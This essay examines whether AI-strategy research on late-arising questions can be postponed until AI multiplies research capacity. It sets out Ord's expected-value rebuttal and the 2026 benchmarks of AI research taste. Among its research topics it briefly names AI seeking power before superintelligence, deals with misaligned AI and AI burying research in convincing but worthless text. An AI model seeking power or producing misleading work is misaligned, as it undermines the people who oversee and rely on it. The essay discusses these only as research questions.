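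Their post appeared on 23 February 2026. Lizka Vaintrob works at Forethought, which also published the proposal to put a superintelligent enforcer on every space probe, and Cotton-Barratt built the 2015 models of work with an uncertain deadline. So the criticism comes from people who take the challenges after an intelligence explosion seriously.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument's first premise is that AI strategy has more open questions than its few researchers can answer, so a year spent on one question can't be spent on another. This is the easiest premise to accept, since there were almost no jobs in several of the causes that MacAskill proposed in late 2025.

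Their next premise is that AI, together with growing human attention, will eventually multiply the world's capacity for strategic research. They say the early period ends a month or two after that capacity reaches a hundred times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something useful. They guess that the period will end in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years (August 2027 to early 2041).

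They therefore argue that research added today could be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, because AI will soon do far more of the same work. In their view, research can wait unless it informs a decision people must make before AI can help, or makes that help come sooner or work better.

The argument also relies on AI progress being somewhat continuous. If small transformations come before large ones, the people making decisions about extremely advanced AI will already have somewhat weaker AI to advise them. They will also see what is coming more clearly than anyone can today. But if AI goes from its present level to superintelligence within weeks, nobody will have much time to use that advice. The paper accepts that superintelligence could then arrive before the early period ends.

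Waiting remains attractive even deep into an intelligence explosion, because next month's AI will be better than this month's. People would therefore have to apply the rule again at each stage. The paper still recommends spending a little time on most postponed questions to get a rough answer, in case people have misjudged what can wait.

### How later work shrinks the value of today's

The 2015 models used logarithmic returns, under which the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work. If the total grows a hundredfold, a unit of work done today becomes about a hundred times less valuable.

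Suppose people put 200 researcher-years into the question of how to divide star systems, and solving it could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with the same uncertainty as in the 2015 example. They would have about a 33% chance of solving it. If AI systems added another 20,000 researcher-years in time, the chance would rise to about 83%. Ten more researcher-years from the space group would add 0.53 percentage points without the AI work and 0.0054 points with it.

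In a forum discussion, Cotton-Barratt defended logarithmic returns as a good starting point for research, but not as a rule for every field. If the value of a unit of work fell only with the square root of the total, the group's work would keep a tenth of its value instead of a hundredth.

Finished work also takes longer than capacity to grow a hundredfold. Suppose a field has already done ten years' worth of research at today's rate, and its capacity grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI labour generally. Capacity reaches a hundred times today's level after about 17 months. Two months later, when the early period ends, the field's total work is only about five times what people would have done alone. By then, work done today has lost about four-fifths of its value, and it takes another year to lose 99%. So researchers should discount a question that must be answered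 just after the early period much less than one that must be answered a year or two later.

### What to keep and what to postpone

The authors propose five groups of questions that people should work on now:

- **Understanding the early period:** which abilities AI will gain and in what order, whether a few companies will dominate, and which institutions will weaken.
- **Preparing for early challenges:** whether AI could seek power before it is superintelligent, how much danger there is of an early coup, and which checks and balances will fail once AI does much of society's work.
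- **Looking ahead:** which conditions at the end of the early period make a good outcome likelier, and which earlier actions people will struggle to reverse.
- **Finding levers:** which uses of AI should arrive first, what to automate early and well, and how to help people cooperate without also helping criminals collude.
- **Clarifying foundations:** what kinds of things AI systems are, and which concepts people need to think about them.

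They would look ahead only as far as a "foresight horizon", perhaps around the time the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reason backwards from a much later period, through several eras of change, to a trustworthy conclusion about what to do now.

This argument reverses the usual burden of proof for topics that come up late. Researchers should start by assuming that a question can wait, then look for a specific reason to answer it now. A field's importance and past neglect aren't reason enough, so several of MacAskill's new causes would face a higher bar, though each field still contains some questions worth working on now.

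| Field | Postpone | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and what people will still need legal systems to do |
| AI safety | How governments could align or use superintelligence | Risks from earlier systems, and how to make those systems trustworthy |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that need very strong AI | Nearer-term coups, and coalitions or precedents against later ones |
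| Space | How to split up galaxies and enforce the split | Useful concepts, coalitions and some scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly what a misaligned AI would have to want in order to accept a deal | When AI systems will be able to make deals |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of report an AI gives about itself | Which systems might deserve moral concern, when, and which early decisions will last |
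| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other) | Most detailed arguments | Basic concepts, and cases that could matter early |

The post gives the space group's original question as an example of something to postpone. A treaty clause on missions beyond the Solar System may be more urgent, because a treaty signed soon could set a lasting precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about closing windows is therefore compatible with the post, which calls for researchers to show that a particular window will close early.

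Some fields might also be better off without a rush of newcomers. cb, an AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thinks digital minds and broad strategy may matter about as much as AI safety. But these fields are so young, with so little feedback or mentorship, that a newcomer could easily do harm by steering them badly. cb would rather most people consider moving into them in three or four years. If AI has taken over much of the research by then, many of those people will be too late to do it.

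### How certain the help would have to be

The main reply came from Ord, in the comments on the post. He accepted that the argument works if we know which topics will get, before anyone needs the answers, more than a hundred times as much work as we could do. He doesn't think we usually know this.

Let *q* be the chance that the hundredfold increase comes in time. If it comes, a unit of work done now keeps 1% of its value, and otherwise it keeps all of it. So

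expected value = *q* × 0.01 + (1 − *q*) × 1

At an even chance, this gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505, so the possibility of a vast amount of AI research only about halves the value of starting now. To match work on an early question, work on a late one must be more valuable in other respects by the factor in the last column of the table.

| Chance of the hundredfold increase | Remaining value of a unit of work now | Advantage a late question needs |
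|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | none |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

Ord points out that people's best option in one category is quite often more than twice as good as their best option in another, so the discount at an even chance would often leave their choice unchanged. At 90%, the discount is a strong consideration, but a researcher's unusual talent for space law might still outweigh it. We would need to be more than 99% sure to get most of the way to a hundredfold discount.

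Adding more AI labour hardly changes this. If AI did ten thousand times as much work instead of a hundred times, the remaining value at a 90% chance of the help arriving would fall only from 10.9% to 10.0%, because nearly all of it comes from the one case in ten where the help doesn't arrive.

Ord was unsure how best to relax the all-or-nothing assumption. If, for example, the amount of work is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold, a unit of work now keeps 37% of its value on average. As in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, a small chance of neglect matters a great deal.

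Ord also applied this to a whole field. With logarithmic returns, a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much total work as an equally important one that AI won't get to in time, and a question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. If a hundred researchers were split between two such questions, about 67 should work on the one that can't wait in the first case and 91 in the second. The remaining 33 or nine could do much more on the other question than produce an occasional rough answer.

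But this rule could still support moving people. Suppose 60 of the hundred researchers already work on the late question. Even with a 50% chance of redundancy, one more researcher is then worth three times as much on the early question as on the late one, and with a 90% chance, fifteen times as much. Ord's calculation is an argument against emptying the late fields, but it doesn't show that they have the right number of people now.

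### Cotton-Barratt's answer

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but had doubts about treating the result as a simple discount. If early work on a late question is useful almost only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should explicitly imagine that situation and plan for it. Cotton-Barratt expected a world without timely help to be considerably worse off, but wasn't sure whether people today would have more or less influence over it.

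This can change the answer a lot. If a unit of work does three times as much good when no help comes, its remaining value at a 90% chance of help is 31% instead of 11%. If it does a third as much good, the figure is 4%. To plan for this case, the space group might write advice that a tired diplomat could use without AI analysis, instead of a theory for later researchers to extend.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested that people might have considerable influence over whether the AI help arrives at all. In the example with star systems, the AI work raises the chance of a solution by 50 percentage points, so raising the chance of getting that work in time from 90% to 91% adds half a percentage point to the chance of a solution. If the group spends its ten researcher-years on the question itself, it adds about 0.06 points on average. Preparing the help is worth nine times as much if the same ten researcher-years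 can gain that one point, but nobody knows how many it takes. The same preparation might also help with other questions.

Some of the authors were already working on this. Between January and April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and various co-authors, including Vaintrob, Hadshar and Finnveden, published designs for AI tools that would help people understand their strategic situation, reason together and coordinate.

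The two men also disagreed about how high *q* can reasonably go. Cotton-Barratt thinks that some work will become so much easier during an explosion that a chance above 90% isn't hard to justify. He compares this to someone predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He starts by assuming that better strategic advice will arrive in good time, partly because he expects plenty of demand for tools that provide it, and then considers exceptions.

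The comparison is less reassuring for a small group of outsiders, because the help could exist without reaching them. Ord replied that he could see the chance going above 90% for some questions, but not many. Outsiders might not have access to the best tools. They might need the analysis earlier than expected, since ideas take time to spread. AI might also become very good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work.

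A few small doubts like these add up quickly. If each of Ord's three obstacles has an independent 10% chance of preventing the help, the chance that it arrives is 73%, and early work keeps about 28% of its value. For the help to be 90% likely to arrive, each obstacle's chance would have to be below 3.5%, and for it to be 99% likely, about a third of one per cent. The obstacles probably aren't independent, because a company that keeps its best AI to itself could cause more than one of them.

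I think... it is fair to say that neither side has an estimate of *q* for any particular question.

### Work that labour alone can't replace

One reader of the post pointed out that AI strategy is almost purely intellectual work, while other kinds of preparation have delays that more thinking can't remove. The reader gave the example of monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them. If a country needs four years to build a network of laboratories, it can't put off starting until AI can design a better one in an afternoon, and coalitions also take time to build.

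Another reader thought that people should study AI welfare now to keep bad norms from becoming permanent, or to establish good ones that are easy to adopt. This fits the list of questions to work on now, which includes which early decisions are likely to last. The two sides mostly disagree about how many detailed questions need answers before anyone proposes a norm. For example, a company can let its models end abusive conversations without first settling which systems are conscious.

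The same reader wondered whether Forethought should be doing strategic research, instead of putting all its effort into a good handover to AI. But doing some of the research might be the best way to prepare the handover. Researchers who have worked on a question may be better at telling whether an AI has answered it well, just as an employer who has done a job can more easily judge applicants for it.

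There may also be questions that people shouldn't hand over even to a very capable AI. In January 2026 Hadshar asked, in *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, which questions people can safely leave to AI systems and which they need to answer themselves. She worried about leaving too many to AI and about leaving too few. How to share out the galaxy might be a question people need to answer themselves, because they could reasonably want a say in the decision as well as a correct answer. In that case AI could do the analysis, but people would still need time to argue about it.

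### Does early course setting survive?

Ord's 2014 advice already favoured meta-level work over direct work on distant risks. A large increase in AI research further weakens the case for early direct work, but it affects each benefit of working early differently.

Course setting could become much more valuable, because nearly all the effort still lies ahead. Suppose AI systems will do 20,000 researcher-years of work on questions with a 10% chance of being the ones that matter. Suppose also that someone spends a researcher-year now and finds questions with a 20% chance. If nobody would otherwise have noticed those questions, finding them doubles the relevant work and adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, on the same logarithmic curve as before.

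But AI systems may be able to choose the direction of research themselves. If they would have found the better questions after doing 1% of the work, finding them early adds only about 0.05 points. That is still ten times what the space group would add with ten researcher-years of direct work once the AI research arrives. So the value of finding better questions early varies by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on how soon AI systems, or the people directing them, would have noticed the same mistake.

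Probably the best reason to keep the foundational questions comes from Vaintrob and colleagues, who think AI might learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it learns to devise better ones. If so, bad concepts could misdirect a great deal of automated work. For example, AI systems could write thousands of careful studies of how states should divide star systems without examining whether states will still exist in a recognisable form. One reader was sceptical, though, because foundational work is also the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

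Serial depth is also still a reason to start early, at least for people who believe that some theory can't be rushed. The paper calls for work to start now on how beings of vastly different size and ability could live together well. The answer may not matter until much later, but finding it could take a long chain of new ideas. This reason no longer applies if AI can work through such a chain in a week.

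The value of growth and self-improvement depends on what people are growing or learning. A young researcher trained to write legal theory could soon be competing with AI systems. Training also looks less worthwhile if the decision is only a few years away. But someone who is trained to judge AI research, or whom several governments trust, may become more useful as the amount of research grows. According to the paper, coalitions formed in the early period could last well into the later one. The paper also doesn't assume that everyone will quickly start deferring to AI advice.

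### How close the labour was in late 2026

AI can already do much of the work predicted of it in mathematics. It has proved major theorems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, judged the solution worthy of "The Book", Paul Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. A mathematician who had decided a few years ago to leave that problem to AI would have lost very little.

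After these results, it is hard to argue that AI can't do long, original reasoning. They are weaker evidence about strategic research, because a mathematician can state exactly what would count as an answer. A computer program can check a proof written in a formal language, but not whether a rule for sharing out star systems is fair or whether China would agree to it.

Experiments are a step closer to strategy, because researchers have to choose what to try with limited resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

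The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although models' final scores show no similar break in trend. If the doubling continued, Opus 5.5's successors would be a hundred times as efficient as the human baseline in about 16 months. That would fall near the early end of the paper's range, but the hundredfold gain would be in the use of computing power, which is not the main constraint in space law.

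Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test, TasteVal, covers only the last two, because it gives every model a fixed problem. It leaves out picking problems, which matters most for course setting. An AI could do very well on TasteVal and still spend 20,000 researcher-years on the wrong question about space.

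TASTE, a test with a confusingly similar name, comes closer to measuring that missing part. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model tested in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest effort and 48% at low effort. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

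With 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 correct choices. Guessing would give 46 on average and could easily give 51, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could judge the proposals at all. Newer models may well do better. But people found the task difficult too. Their initial preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, and agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals and Anthropic kept only confident judgements. If experts agree so little about which research is worth doing, developers have little to train a model on.

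In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators doubted that improvement on one hard-to-check test currently carries over very well to others. With many such tests, developers might find training methods that do carry over. Ord makes the related point that companies use reinforcement learning mainly for skills whose results they can verify and that they care enough about to train. Progress on benchmarks may therefore overstate progress on everything else.

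Evaluators are only beginning to test skills close to strategy. One of the five tasks in METR's September assessment of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone who defers a question until AI is good enough to work on it, because they need to recognise when that happens.

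### When answers pile up

Even good research by AI helps only if people can check and use it. If AI speeds up producing ideas but not testing them, untested ideas pile up. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues found that 41% of scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Strategic research doesn't usually need experiments, but somebody still has to find the mistakes in a proposal and persuade governments to adopt it.

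Suppose people must check every AI-written study before they rely on it, and checking a study takes a tenth as long as writing one. The same staff could check at most ten times as much research as they used to write, however much AI produces. With logarithmic returns, early work would keep about a tenth of its value instead of a hundredth. If AI could do the checking reliably, this limit would disappear. One of the early challenges Vaintrob and colleagues identify is making sure that AI helps research instead of burying it in convincing but worthless text.

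*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference by a co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues for a lower limit in software. Before AI, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of an engineer's job. AI has sped up that part, but not deciding what to build or delivering software that engineers understand well enough to take responsibility for. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers' output would rise by half. The keynote also reports that over about two years, the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

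Deciding and delivering may take up an even larger share of strategic research. For the same people to produce a hundred times as much, AI would have to take over the work that now fills 99% of their time. It could do that if people trusted it to choose questions and check answers, but the evidence from 2026 is weakest on those two tasks. So a chance of 90% or more looks too high for most strategic questions that will become urgent within the next few years, though not for well-defined technical ones.

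A delay in AI's strategic ability would also change which questions can wait. The paper defines the early period as the time before strategic research gets its hundredfold boost, and notes that a great deal could happen in that period if the ability arrives late. AI could already be running factories, writing laws and designing probes while people still had to work out how to respond without its help. Claims in space might then need to be settled before AI could help with them, and the space group could no longer postpone its question.
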